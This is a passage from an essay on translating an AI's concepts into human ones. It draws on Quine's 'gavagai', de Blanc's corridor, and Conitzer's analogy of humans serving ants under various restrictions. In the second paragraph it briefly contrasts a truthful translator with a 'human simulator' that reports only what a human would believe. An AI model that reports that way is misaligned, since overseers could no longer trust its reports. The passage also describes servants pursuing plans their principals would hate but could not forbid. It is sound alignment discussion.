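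W. V. Quine raised the opposite worry, that there may be too many translations. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine concluded that different translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers were disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them correct.

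Much of this indeterminacy is harmless in practice. If one translation of the AI's belief mentions the diamond and another mentions all the undetached parts of the diamond, both will report a theft at the same moment. No possible test could rule out Quine's alternatives, but a direct translator and a human simulator will give different answers when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera.

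Some ties matter, though. In de Blanc's corridor, the middle square of the new model corresponds equally well to the second and third squares of the old one. If the goal was to stand on the second square, someone has to decide whether the middle square counts, because studying the corridor further won't settle it.

### Humans in the service of ants

A translation can be accurate and still leave out most of what an AI could do for people. Examples are hard to give because nobody can describe an option that no human could think of. Vincent Conitzer gets around this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans who serve ants and do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it. He sets aside how anyone could make humans do this and asks only whether the ants would benefit.

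His chapter includes short memoirs by these humans. In one, the humans build bridges for the colony and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, so they go on doing their usual jobs when the ants start dying in large numbers. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms, release them next to the colonies, and then kill them. The ants would have hated this plan but could never have forbidden it, because they have no concept of a farm.

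Ants could try to prevent such plans by restricting what humans may do. Conitzer imagines several arrangements:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tell the ants things, but not act | They report where food and predators are, but can't explain infection, and a fungus spreads |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
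| Do anything that leaves the Ant Hill as it is | They guard against disease, meteorites and volcanoes, but the ants can never leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about what that is, and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

Researchers have made similar proposals for AI, such as building one that only answers questions or one that infers people's preferences from their behaviour. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) instead proposes that people specify the lasting objects that matter and machines infer the processes that involve them. This would keep the AI's reasoning tied to things people care about. But if ants drew up such a list, it might include the nest, the queen, food and anteaters, and would leave out the fungus.

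Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident that people could follow everything important an AI discovered, even with plenty of time and help. He points out that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still have little intuitive grasp of it. He accepts, though, that people might be able to follow such discoveries, and that AI may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants.

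The comparison with ants leaves out people's ability to refer to things they don't understand. A villager in 1348 had no concept of a bacterium, but she could have asked a doctor from the future to stop whatever was killing her neighbours, then counted the funerals to see whether it had worked. As far as anyone knows, ants can't make a request like that. Human concepts could therefore guide an AI long after people had stopped following its reasoning, provided they could still recognise a good result.

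They would be a poor guide to unfamiliar kinds of results. Suppose the doctor couldn't cure the villager but offered to run an exact copy of her mind on a computer after her death. Her concept of survival never had to cover such a case, and philosophers still disagree about it. Conitzer's council has the same difficulty with the ants. He doubts that there is an answer to what ants would want in such cases, because an ant that could understand the question would be a very different creature. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on a human view of what is good for ants.

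The villager could at least take lessons, as the grandmasters did. After a few years, she might be able to answer the doctor, though her answer could depend on who taught her.
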